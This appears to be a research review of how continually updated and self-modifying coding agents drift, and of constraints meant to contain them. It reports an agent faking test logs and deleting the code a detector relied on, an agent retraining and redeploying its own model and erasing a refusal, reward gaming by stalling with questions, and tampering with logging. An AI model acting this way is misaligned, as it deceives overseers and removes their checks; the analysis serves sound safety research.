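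In the other, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Its editing rate began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

In the earlier example of file deletion, feedback gradually taught an assistant to stop asking questions, whereas Composer drifted toward asking too many. The direction of the drift depends on the details of the reward, which can be hard to get right in advance. At one update every five hours, 1,000 updates would take about seven months.

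Cursor's experience is also evidence that frequent updates can be manageable. Its engineers caught and corrected both problems, and Jackson and colleagues argue that real users expose this kind of cheating better than a simulation does. Their argument is strongest for failures that annoy users, and weak for behavior that users like, as with GPT-4o, or rare damage that they don't notice.

### How far the large developers have gone

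The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale hadn't yet reached the most capable models and might still be some way off. By the fall, the large developers were still releasing separate, named versions, sometimes close together. Last Week in AI (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29.

Developers can still collect feedback from users and train on it before releasing a separate version. A model can also change without a new name, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI repeatedly updated it. Large developers use live feedback to change weights, but the public evidence suggests they do it between releases, and Cursor's five-hour cycle remains unusual.

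### Agents that retrain their own model

In Cursor's system, engineers decide what the model trains on and when a new version goes live. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes experiments in which a coding agent made both decisions itself.

Irregular, a security research company, used one open-weight model to power both a coding agent and an application that the agent had to maintain. The application was supposed to translate plain requests into an invented query language, but at first it got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to fix the problem, without mentioning training.

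The agent concluded that the shared model was the cause. It fine-tuned the model and deployed the new version, which changed both the application and every later copy of the agent.

Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole process. Agents proposed it more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less often when the application's code had an obvious fix. Irregular had given the agent everything it needed, including the ability to deploy a model, so the experiments don't measure how often this happens in ordinary companies.

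In further experiments, Irregular showed that retraining a model this way could have side effects well beyond the repair. The model could absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. Retraining by an agent also removed a refusal the model had learned. Both changes affected every service that used the model.

An agent that does this with the existing training code still obeys a weights-only rule. So the company has to decide who picks the training data, who picks the timing, and who may release the result.

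### When a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that continual learning undermines the usual way of checking AI systems, in which an evaluator tests a model and writes a report before the developer releases it. If the model keeps learning after release, its users soon have a different model from the one the report describes.

Its example gives several ways this could happen without any attack. The coding assistant might learn about exploiting software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might refuse less, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a legitimate purpose. It might also learn to recognize the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and respond to them more cautiously than to ordinary requests.

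These cases are hypothetical, and there is a good reply to the general argument. Weights are numbers in a file, so a company can save every version, test it before release, and restore an earlier one if something goes wrong. Cursor already tests each new version. Saving them all would also be cheap. If an assistant with 7 billion weights were updated every five hours, a year of versions would take up roughly 25 terabytes (about 1,750 files of 14 gigabytes each), which would fit on a few hard drives.

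This largely answers the complaint that nobody has tested the model in use, but it gives less assurance that the tests are good enough. A company that updates its model every five hours can't have experts test each version for weeks, so it has to rely on quick automatic tests, and OpenAI's update passed much more extensive testing than that.

Frequent releases also increase the chance of releasing a faulty version. Suppose one new version in 100 has a serious fault, and the tests catch 90% of these faults. A company that releases five versions a year would release a faulty one about once in 200 years. If it released 1,750 a year, nearly two of them would be faulty. Smaller updates are presumably less likely to introduce a serious fault, so the real difference should be smaller. But the tests still have to become more reliable as releases become more frequent.

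A system may do well on a series of tests and then do badly with little warning. Bach and colleagues describe earlier research in which a model stayed safe under small changes to its weights, then abruptly became unsafe once the changes passed a certain size. A version of the model close to that threshold could pass the same tests as one far from it.

Restoring an old version brings back the old weights but not the files the assistant has deleted since. If the change was gradual, the company also has to decide how far back to go. In the file-deletion example, the chance of deleting without asking passed 1% at around update 230. Going back to that point from update 1,000 would also discard anything useful the assistant learned in the about 770 updates in between.

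The reply works best when there is one model and one release process. Jackson and colleagues mention that Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. If 10,000 teams each had an assistant that updated once a day, the company would have 10,000 new versions to test every day, each trained on different feedback. And if an agent can replace the model on its own, as in Irregular's experiments, the new version may be in use before anyone knows it needs testing.

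## Compare weight updates with changes to code

Weight updates can erode refusals, and their effects can spread and build up. A weights-only rule could still be worth having if changes to code are more dangerous. A system might rewrite its scaffold, training code or architecture. Most experiments so far concern the scaffold, because an agent can rewrite it without training a new model.

### What each kind of change adds

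*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat et al., 2026) describes a system that can change both an agent's code and its weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 studies the records of an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, then either rewrites the agent's scaffold or trains a LoRA adapter for its weights.

They tried this on three tasks. The LawBench task is to choose the right criminal charge from 191 options, given a summary of a Chinese case. The TriMul task is to write fast GPU code for an operation used in predicting protein structures. The third task is to remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Higher scores are better on all three.

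| Task | Start | Scaffold changes only | Scaffold and weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| TriMul (reward) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Denoising (score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Scaffold changes produced about 64% of the total gain on LawBench and 80% on denoising, but only 1% on TriMul. So adding weight updates helped on every task, but by very different amounts.

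The experiment doesn't show what weight updates alone would have achieved, because the system started using them only after scaffold changes stopped helping. On LawBench, the training also scored the model's attempts on the test cases, so some of the last 20 points may not carry over to new cases.

Hebbar and colleagues argue that weight updates add knowledge that no scaffold edit can provide. Their denoising result is weak evidence for this. The improvement came with two lines of code that the retrained model wrote to round the estimates to whole numbers and remove negative ones. A scaffold edit could have added the same two lines, although the system never proposed such an edit.

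*Beyond Weight Updates* (Chen, 2026) tests a coding agent after training its weights with reinforcement learning, after using an automatic search to improve its prompts, tools and saved skills, and after doing both.

| Benchmark | Neither | Weights only | Scaffold only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| OfficeBench (office tasks) | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
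| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

Neither weight updates nor code changes were consistently stronger. The weight training took about 800 GPU-hours, while the scaffold search needed no GPU training. These appear to be single runs, so the small differences may be noise.

Both papers measure performance, not safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested safety after several kinds of self-improvement. Every model that trained on data it had generated became less safe. But a coding agent with frozen weights also went from refusing 99.4% of requests for harmful code to refusing 54.4% after it saved strategies from three rounds of fixing bugs. In another experiment, an automatic search for a better workflow cut refusals from 36.3% to 5.6%. The models and tests differed, so these figures can't show which kind of change reduces safety more,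 but they do show that keeping the weights fixed didn't preserve it.

### The argument that data matters more than architecture

In a research agenda on supervising AIs that improve AIs, Pope and two collaborators tentatively argue that it is riskier for AI systems to improve their training data than their training algorithms. They count the architecture, the optimizer and the loss function as training algorithms.

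Their main reason is that a model's behavior comes mostly from its data. Changing the architecture might make a model worse at learning from its prompt, but is unlikely to make it more hostile or biased. They also expect existing safety training to keep working after most such changes, perhaps with some tedious adjustment.

Data can also amplify a model's faults. Suppose a model filters the training text for its successor and is slightly biased against some group. In each round it discards 10% of the favorable passages about the group and 5% of the hostile ones. After 20 rounds, the ratio of hostile to favorable text has almost tripled without any change to the code, even if the bias never grows.

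Another reason Pope's agenda prioritizes data is that, when it was written, models could already curate data but were far from human level at AI research. That reason is weaker now that systems such as SIA rewrite scaffolds and choose training methods.

The argument is strongest for architecture and weakest for the loss function. Setting the loss function's weight on human correction to zero changes the training algorithm, but it is hardly neutral about values. The argument also doesn't cover the scaffold, where developers usually put permission checks and logging. A code change there can remove the checks, and one well-known system did something close to this.

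### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own Python code. The system tests each new version on coding problems, whereas Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would need a proof that a change is an improvement.

The first agent had a frozen model and two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from its archive. The agent then added a new feature to its own code, based on its evaluation logs. New versions joined the archive if they could still edit code, even if they scored worse than their parents. The agents couldn't edit the procedure that chose parents and maintained the archive.

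On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems, compared with 20.0% for the first one. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included a more precise file editor and a way to make several attempts and pick the best. The improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench problems and the final one solved 59.5%.

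Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* also reports that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. It later read the log and took it as evidence that its changes had passed. This failure came from the frozen model rather than from a code change.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the system to fix the problem. Their scaffold added special markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the model's own text contained those markers, a detector flagged it as an imitated tool call. One agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, even though it had been instructed not to change them. The model could still invent test results, but the detector could no longer catch it doing so.

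The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the code. Another agent reached 1.67 out of 2 without cheating.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of malicious behavior, and the experiment ran in a sandbox. The experiment is still a good reply to Pope's argument. Bad training data can make an assistant behave badly while its logs still record what it does. An edit like this one can remove that record without correcting the behavior.

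### How far each change can reach

In principle, code changes can alter a system's behavior more than weight updates can. Zhang and colleagues point out that Python can express any computation, whereas weight updates stay within the fixed family of functions that the architecture allows. A code change can even replace the model.

In practice, the parts that stay fixed limit both kinds of change. In SIA, no scaffold edit improved TriMul much until the weights changed too. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) reports a similar limit on the geometry problem of placing 11 points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. The score leveled off at 0.0219 with frozen weights and reached 0.0361 when the weights could change as well.

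Weight updates have the opposite limit, because training can't extend what the scaffold connects to.

### Whether a reviewer can read the difference

Changes to code are clearly easier to review than weight updates. The edit that defeated the detector takes up about a page, and a reviewer can see exactly which lines the agent removed. A reviewer of a weight update has to run the model from before and after the update to find out how its behavior changed.

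Someone can read an edit without understanding it, though. The agent's comment on that edit was "Use structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. Only someone who knew that the detector relied on the markers would have seen the problem.

The workflow that cut refusals to 5.6% looked even more harmless, and no single line of it was at fault. It generated three answers and picked the best. Shao and colleagues found that the picking step tended to prefer more detailed answers, which were often more harmful when the request was for malicious code.

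AI reviewers can help detect harmful code changes. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) planted harmful edits and similar harmless ones in real code changes. The best model judged 90.4% of the edits correctly when it was told which edit to check. When the models had to find the harmful edits themselves, the most successful one found 86.7% of them and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones.

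That error rate matters if harmful edits are rare. If 10 edits in 1,000 were harmful, the reviewer would flag about 9 of them and 92 harmless ones, so people would have to check about 100 edits to find the 9. This is still far more practical than searching through changed weights.

### Whether the change can be undone

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that weight changes, unlike changes to text, "cannot be precisely rolled back". This is true of part of an update, but a company can reverse a whole update if it saved the old weights. Code is easier to repair selectively, because an engineer can often reverse one edit and keep the rest.

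Reversing a code edit gets harder as later edits build on it. Wang and colleagues searched the published runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine for tampering, meaning edits that compromise how a system runs, scores or records its own versions. The final best agents contained an average of 3.5 instances, some from the first ten rounds. Reversing an early edit could break features added over dozens of later rounds. If the edit had distorted the scores, the system might also have kept the wrong versions ever since.

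A company that changes both weights and code also has to keep the two compatible. According to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), new weights change how a model fails, which makes older checks in the scaffold obsolete. Suppose a company has released four versions of its assistant, each with new weights and a new scaffold. These can be paired in 16 ways, but the company has tested only the four pairs it released. If it restores last month's weights but keeps today's scaffold, it is running an untested pair.

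*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that rollback "covers only effects within its recovery model". Restoring old code or old weights won't retrieve an email the assistant has sent.

### Whether the change can add channels or permissions

A code change can add a tool, which a weight update can't do. For example, an engineer could connect the coding assistant to the live database with a few lines of code and a password.

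The password matters because, if the assistant writes those lines itself but its account has no access to the database, the connection will fail. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* recommends that creating a capability should not also confer authority. A code change is most dangerous when the scaffold has broad permissions and relies on its own code to restrict their use, because deleting the restriction then has the same effect as granting a new permission.

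A weight update can also make an assistant use access that it already had. Suppose the assistant's account can publish code to customers, but the assistant has always left that step to a programmer. After an update that rewards finished tasks, it might start publishing code by itself, even though its permissions haven't changed.

### Whether the change can disable logging or checks

Lin and colleagues argue that once a system can redesign itself, any guardrail or permission check in its design becomes one more thing for it to optimize. The published runs give this some support. Wang and colleagues found possible tampering in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds, and 30% of the problems were in code that keeps records. These figures are rough because the AI reviewer that produced them had missed a quarter of the planted edits in the earlier test. The definition of tampering also ignores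 intent, so it includes careless mistakes.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a self-editing agent whose safeguards are all in parts it can't modify, so it can't remove them directly. A weights-only rule also prevents direct removal if it really stops the system from changing the code.

A system can still get past a check without editing it. Luo and colleagues trained a model to pack circles into a square and deliberately left some checks out of the scoring program. The model soon scored 35.46 with an arrangement that broke the rules, and an outside evaluator gave it zero. After a repair, the model found a second gap, again without altering the program, which allowed slightly too much overlap between circles.

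Other checks, such as refusals, are trained into the weights, and fine-tuning can erode them. A code change can weaken or remove the checks that a developer wrote into the scaffold, so an assistant that relies on both kinds is vulnerable to either type of change.

### When fixed code writes new code

To compare weight updates with changes to code, we have to be able to tell them apart. This is difficult when the system is a coding assistant, because its job is to write and run programs.

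Suppose the company freezes the assistant's scaffold, including a check that requires permission before the assistant deletes files. A programmer asks for help with a full disk, and the assistant writes a script that deletes old files and schedules it to run every night. The weights and the scaffold haven't changed, but the assistant's script now deletes files without permission.

The assistant could also write a new scaffold. The smallest coding agent described earlier has about 100 lines of code. If the assistant can reach its own model from the command line, it can write a similar program that sends text to the model and runs whatever commands come back, with no log and no permission check. Inspecting the company's official scaffold would not reveal this, because that code would be unchanged.

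Some agents already make tools as they work. Ren and colleagues describe Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own scaffold, especially its tools, while fixing software. Shao and colleagues used pairs of tasks to test the risks of agents making their own tools. In one pair, an agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive and could save the tool it made. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Across eight models and 25 pairs, the second task ended unsafely 65.5% of the time on average, because the saved tool had a flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

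Wang and colleagues also examined ScientistOne, a research system whose agents edit their workspaces and shared settings but don't redesign the system's scaffold. The AI reviewer found possible tampering in 29.6% of ScientistOne's rounds. That is less than half the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but a rule against self-modification might not have covered any of these cases.

A change to code can also add learned weights, which makes the two kinds of change harder to separate. In SIA's scaffold-only phase on LawBench, the language model's weights stayed frozen, but the system rebuilt the scaffold around a small statistical classifier with learned weights of its own.

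A weights-only rule that covers only the official scaffold therefore leaves a large gap. To close it, the rule would have to cover every program the assistant can write and run, and writing and running programs is most of a coding assistant's job.

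## Choose constraints that limit behavior itself

A company can't list every program its coding assistant might write, but it can limit what those programs can do and constrain how the assistant is trained. Constraints can act on the weights, the internal activations, the outputs, the training data or the permissions that the scaffold grants. Only limits on permissions hold no matter how the weights change. The others either make bad behavior less likely without ruling it out, or guarantee something much narrower than good behavior.

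### Ranges for the weights

Capping the number of trained parameters guarantees little, because changing one parameter can be enough to switch a network from one behavior to another. Capping the length of an update guarantees little too, because a short update can also switch the behavior. To set a useful limit, the company has to start from the behavior it wants to keep and work out which weight changes preserve it.

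In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) limit a model's behavior by giving each weight its own range. They choose the ranges so that every model inside them meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an old task. Suppose a tiny assistant asks before deleting a file whenever 2a + b is greater than 1, and its weights are a = 1 and b = 0.5. If a must stay between 0.8 and 1.2, and b between 0 and 1, then 2a + b is at least 1.6, so every permitted version asks. Training can use any data and any method, as long as the trainer moves each weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. Since every later version must stay inside the same ranges, small updates can't add up to a violation of the requirement.

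The worst case is hard to compute for a deep network. The usual tool is interval arithmetic, which computes a lowest and highest value for each number in the network without accounting for how the numbers depend on each other. If h lies between 0 and 1, then h − h is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors grow from layer to layer, so the early layers of a deep network are left with almost no room to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a small digit classifier, the last layer of an image network, and single-layer classifiers that sort text using the frozen outputs of larger models. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the approach to reinforcement learning and reports the same problem with depth.

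The guarantee also covers only an average over examples from a stated source, so an assistant could meet the requirement and still fail badly on one prompt in 10,000. The worst-case error measured on 10,000 test examples has to be at least 1.5 percentage points below the permitted error to allow for sampling at 99% confidence.

### Weights and activations together

For whole language models, researchers have had to use constraints that are not proven to limit behavior. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to preserve refusals during fine-tuning by restricting both weight updates and activations.

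To constrain the weights, they recorded the lists of numbers that certain matrices received while the original model was refusing harmful prompts. They then removed the part of each update that would change how those matrices respond to such lists. For instance, if harmful prompts always produced the list (1, 0), training could change how a matrix handles the second number but not the first. To constrain the activations, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into separate features, and penalized changes in the features connected with refusal.

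Their argument for using both constraints considers one layer with weights W and input h. Leaving aside the layer's final nonlinear step, a small change gives

**change in output ≈ W × (change in h) + (change in W) × h**

The weight constraint keeps the second term near zero on harmful prompts, but the first term can still be large. Protecting a matrix's response to its old inputs is therefore not enough when training elsewhere in the network changes those inputs. Nadaf's experiment also suggests this. Removing a harmful subspace from the activations prevented misalignment, but blocking it in the weight updates did not. The argument doesn't rule out every weight limit, because if no weight in the network moved, the same prompt would produce the same activations.

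Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on sentiment, news topics and grade-school math. After ordinary fine-tuning, a classifier flagged 66.0% of Llama-3-8B's replies to harmful prompts as unsafe. The best of five earlier defenses lowered this to 17.6%. The combined method lowered it to 9.8%, with task accuracy as high as with ordinary fine-tuning. In all four models, the combined method did better than either constraint alone, although the weight constraint alone beat most of the earlier defenses.

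These results are good evidence that weight constraints of this kind still allow some unsafe behavior, but so does the combined method. With it, Mistral-7B still gave unsafe replies 24.2% of the time. Llama-2-7B did so 30.8% of the time when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, and high learning rates raised the rate to 68%. The method also requires full access to the model and an autoencoder trained on about 100 million tokens. The tests mainly used openly harmful requests, so they don't show whether the method would prevent dangerous answers to innocent questions.

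### The KL penalty

The most common constraint on outputs is to penalize divergence from the original model during training:

**loss = task loss + λ × KL(new‖old)**

The number λ sets how much each nat of divergence adds to the loss. At λ = 0, training does not penalize divergence from the old model, and at a very high λ it barely changes the model's behavior. The penalty does not cap divergence, so training can still produce a large divergence if the task loss falls by enough to outweigh the penalty. Computing the penalty takes little extra compute. With a LoRA adapter, the trainer gets the old model's probabilities by running the network once more with the adapter switched off.

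If the divergence does turn out to be small, Pinsker's inequality gives a guarantee:

**change in the probability of any event ≤ √(KL / 2)**

If an update is limited to a KL divergence of 0.01 nats for one token, it can change the probability of any choice for that token by at most √0.005, or about 0.07. An assistant that had a 10% chance of starting its reply with a certain word would then have at most about a 17% chance.

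But the assistant acts through whole replies, and divergence adds up over their tokens. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the total for a sequence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token reply totals 10 nats. The limit is then √5, or about 2.2, which rules nothing out because a probability can't change by more than 1. Ten nats is enough to raise the chance of some action from one in a million to 75%. Keeping the limit at 0.07 for the whole reply would require an average divergence of 0.00001 nats per token.

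The sum is also exact only if the trainer measures the divergence on text generated by the new model. In supervised fine-tuning, the text usually comes from the training examples. The measurement is then only a proxy for the true total, as *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) points out for a similar penalty.

Averaging over prompts hides even more. A divergence of 20 nats is enough to raise a reply's probability from two in a billion to 100%. If this happens on one prompt in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the average rises by 20 / 10,000 = 0.002 nats. A developer who saw only the average would probably conclude that the update had done nothing.

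Real training does concentrate its changes in a small fraction of tokens, at least within replies. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on math. The two models' probabilities were almost identical at more than 83% of token positions with one training method and more than 98% with another. When the old model wrote solutions with a small fraction of the tokens taken from the new model, it recovered the improvement. Putting a similarly small number of the old model's tokens into the new model's solutions erased the improvement.

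A model can also gain a lot of faulty reward while its KL penalty stays low. Suppose a scoring program overrates one particular reply by a million points, and the model gives that reply one time in a billion. Raising that chance to one in a thousand adds about 1,000 points to the average reward but only about 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that KL penalties fail for this reason when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than exponentially as the error grows.

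The penalty is only as good as the model it measures divergence from. Cohen and colleagues consider an original model that imitates trusted people. Suppose the people never delete a file without asking, but the imitation does so 0.5% of the time because its training data can't rule out that they would. A new model that does the same has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the people. They also prove that in situations unlike any in the training data, an idealized imitator leaves so many actions open that an agent can pursue its reward almost freely with only a small total divergence. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly. They found a milder version of it in a real language model and describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet build the version they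 analyze.

### Five defenses against emergent misalignment

Despite these weaknesses, a KL penalty can work well in practice. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared it with four other defenses that a company could apply while fine-tuning:

- **KL penalty.** They used λ = 0.1 and measured the divergence on the fine-tuning data itself.
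- **Feature distance.** This method, called LDIFS, penalizes the distance between the new and old activations at every fifth layer.
- **Persona vector.** They added an "evil" direction to the activations during training and left it out afterwards. Since the added direction already pushes the model toward bad answers, training has less reason to change the weights that way.
- **Inoculation prompt.** The system prompt during training was "You are an evil, malicious assistant." The reasoning is the same as for the persona vector.
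- **Interleaving.** They mixed in ordinary, safe examples equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Interleaving++ is a better way to choose the safe examples. It prioritizes examples that misaligned models predict much worse than the aligned model does. Many of the top examples were refusals, which made the fine-tuned model's answers less coherent, so the method filters out refusals.

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four harmful datasets (insecure code and subtly bad legal, medical and security advice). They then asked the eight standard questions, each in three formats. The second column below shows the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the four datasets. The other columns give the researchers' own overall ratings, which are also based on a model with 32 billion weights and several benign tasks.

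| Defense | Misaligned answers (7B) | Prevents broad misalignment | Learns benign tasks | Can still learn the narrow flaw | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | – | – | – | – |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Feature distance | 18.8% | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
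| Interleaving | 2.2% | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rating for inoculation prompts overstates their effect in the smaller model, where they removed less than half of the misalignment. They worked much better in the larger model. The column on the narrow flaw matters to customers who want a model to have that flaw for a good reason, such as security exercises. With the KL penalty, the share of flawed answers to coding requests fell from 52% to 26%.

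Kaczér and colleagues invented an algebra task to test whether the defenses also block harmless learning. In this task, the symbols for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division swap meanings. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 30% to 38% on the three swapped versions. With the KL penalty, it scored 0% to 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did not hurt performance on the version with normal symbols.

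The penalty blocked the swapped task because it applies to unfamiliar answers whether or not they are harmful. If "+" now means multiplication, the right answer to 2 + 3 is 6, to which the original model assigns a very low probability. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to certainty adds a penalty of 13.8 nats, whether the answer is 6 or a dangerous command. *CARE-RFT* (2026) describes a related problem in reinforcement learning, where the penalty discourages ways of reasoning that the original model rarely uses.

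It is less clear how often this matters for realistic tasks. Before training, the model scored 0% on a test of Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 42%, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty raised it to 45%.

A different weakness appeared in reinforcement learning, where the persona vector made the model worse at the task it was being trained on. Without any defense, a smaller Qwen model improved from 66% to 91% on math problems. Interleaving did not reduce this improvement, and with a KL penalty the model still reached 88%. With the persona vector at the strength used in the other experiments, it fell to 38%.

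Interleaving++ is therefore the best default of the five defenses, although most of the scores come from single runs and all five were sensitive to their settings. None is guaranteed to work. Kaczér and colleagues also cite work in which misalignment returned after a little more training without the KL penalty, so a company would have to use its defense in every update.

### What certificates for training data cover

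Some constraints on training data do come with proofs. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far an attacker could move the weights by changing a limited number of examples. Suppose each batch has 100 examples, the trainer limits every entry of each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.01. Replacing one example can change each entry of the average gradient by at most 0.02, which changes the corresponding weight by at most 0.0002 in that step. Over 1,000 steps, replacing one example per batch could move a weight by 0.2 in either direction. The true range is wider because changing the weights also changes the gradients of the other examples.

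The method computes these ranges during training and then checks what every model inside them would do. It usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. But its bounds weaken exponentially with network depth because it relies on interval arithmetic and similar techniques. The experiments used small networks, or retrained only the last layers of somewhat larger ones, such as a model that steers a car.

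Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use a different method for language models. They split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 groups of 100, fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-weight model on each group, and combined the copies' outputs by vote. Changing one example can affect only one copy, which in the worst case moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. A choice therefore withstands k changes if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes, and a unanimous choice withstands 249 changes. In the typical test case, an attacker had to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to get a different valid tool call.

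Running all 500 copies one after another on a single GPU raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. The guarantee also shrinks quickly for open-ended text. With 20 copies trained on human preferences, it covered about the first eight tokens of a reply if an attacker changed one example, and about one token if they changed nine. Ghitu and Wicker exclude attacks through the prompt and list hidden triggers as an open problem.

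Differential privacy limits the influence of each training record in a more general way. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible results,

**P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ**

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. To provide this guarantee, the trainer limits the size of each example's gradient, averages the gradients and adds random noise. Suppose training without one programmer's bug report has a 0.1% chance of producing an assistant that deletes files without asking. At ε = 2, including the report can raise that chance to at most about 0.74%.

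The largest model in Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) has 1 billion weights. Google trained it from scratch with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and found no memorized training text. But the model scored 11% on a trivia test, compared with 40% for a similar model trained without differential privacy, and Google judges it about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier.

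Differential privacy reduces quality less in fine-tuning. Grigorenko and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, trained a code-completion model with 4 billion weights on the company's private code. As judged by another language model, it kept about 70% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning while using a hundredth of the data. An attack designed to identify which code was in the training set scored 0.61 instead of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing. But ε was about 30, and e^30 is about 10 trillion, so the formal guarantee is very weak and the evidence of protection comes almost entirely from the attack's low score.

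Even with a small ε, many records together can change the assistant's behavior a lot. For five records at ε = 2, the factor e^ε becomes e^10, or about 22,000. If thousands of programmers score the assistant lower whenever it asks a question, differential privacy will still let it learn to stop asking, because that pattern doesn't depend on any one record. The guarantee also weakens if the same record goes into several updates. Differential privacy therefore suits a company worried about a leaked password or a single malicious bug report, but it does little to prevent drift.

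### Permissions and saved versions

No weight update can get the coding assistant into a database that its account can't reach. This guarantee covers every prompt and every reply, however long, if two conditions hold. Something outside the assistant's control, such as the operating system or the database server, has to enforce the limit, and every program the assistant writes, including any it schedules for later, has to run under the same restricted account.

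Permissions can also limit how much the assistant does. If it may delete at most 20 files an hour, then even after a bad update it can delete at most 480 in a day, provided that overwriting a file counts as deleting it. If the system also moves deleted files to storage that the assistant can't empty, people can recover them.

Restricting an assistant's permissions makes it less useful. An assistant that can't publish code needs a person to do it, and a person who has to approve 200 requests a day may stop reading them. Permissions also can't prevent harm from actions the assistant is supposed to take. It can write insecure code in a file it is allowed to edit, and a programmer may then run that code with much broader permissions. The software that enforces the limits may also have flaws, and an update that makes the assistant better at finding flaws in general could help it find these.

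Saved versions let the company recover from failures that get past the other constraints. Restoring a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, works however far training has moved them. The company should save the matching prompts, notes, tools and scaffold in the same package, so it never has to run an untested combination. The assistant must not be able to change or delete the package.

Going back to a saved version discards later learning, and it helps only if somebody notices the problem and the saved version didn't already have it. If no saved version is trustworthy, the company can take the assistant offline, since a coding assistant can usually be unavailable for an afternoon. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues accept this as a valid response but prefer updates with a guarantee for systems that have to stay available.

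### A set for the coding assistant

The company should start with permissions, because they protect it from the failures that would harm it most. The assistant should work on a separate copy of the project, under an account with no access to the live database, the scaffold, the training system or the saved versions. A programmer should review its changes before they reach customers. Hourly backups of the working copy that the assistant can't access would limit the loss from a bad deletion to about an hour's work.

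Next, it should keep one complete package that people have tested thoroughly, and practice switching back to that package. If updates are frequent, the package should stay available even after hundreds of newer versions have passed their automatic tests.

For training, the best-supported choice is to mix in about 5% of carefully selected safe examples. Some should show the assistant asking before it deletes a file, since general safety data may not cover this habit. The company should also cap how many examples come from any one programmer. This cap is much weaker than differential privacy but takes almost no extra work. Differential privacy is worth the extra trouble if the bug reports contain secrets.

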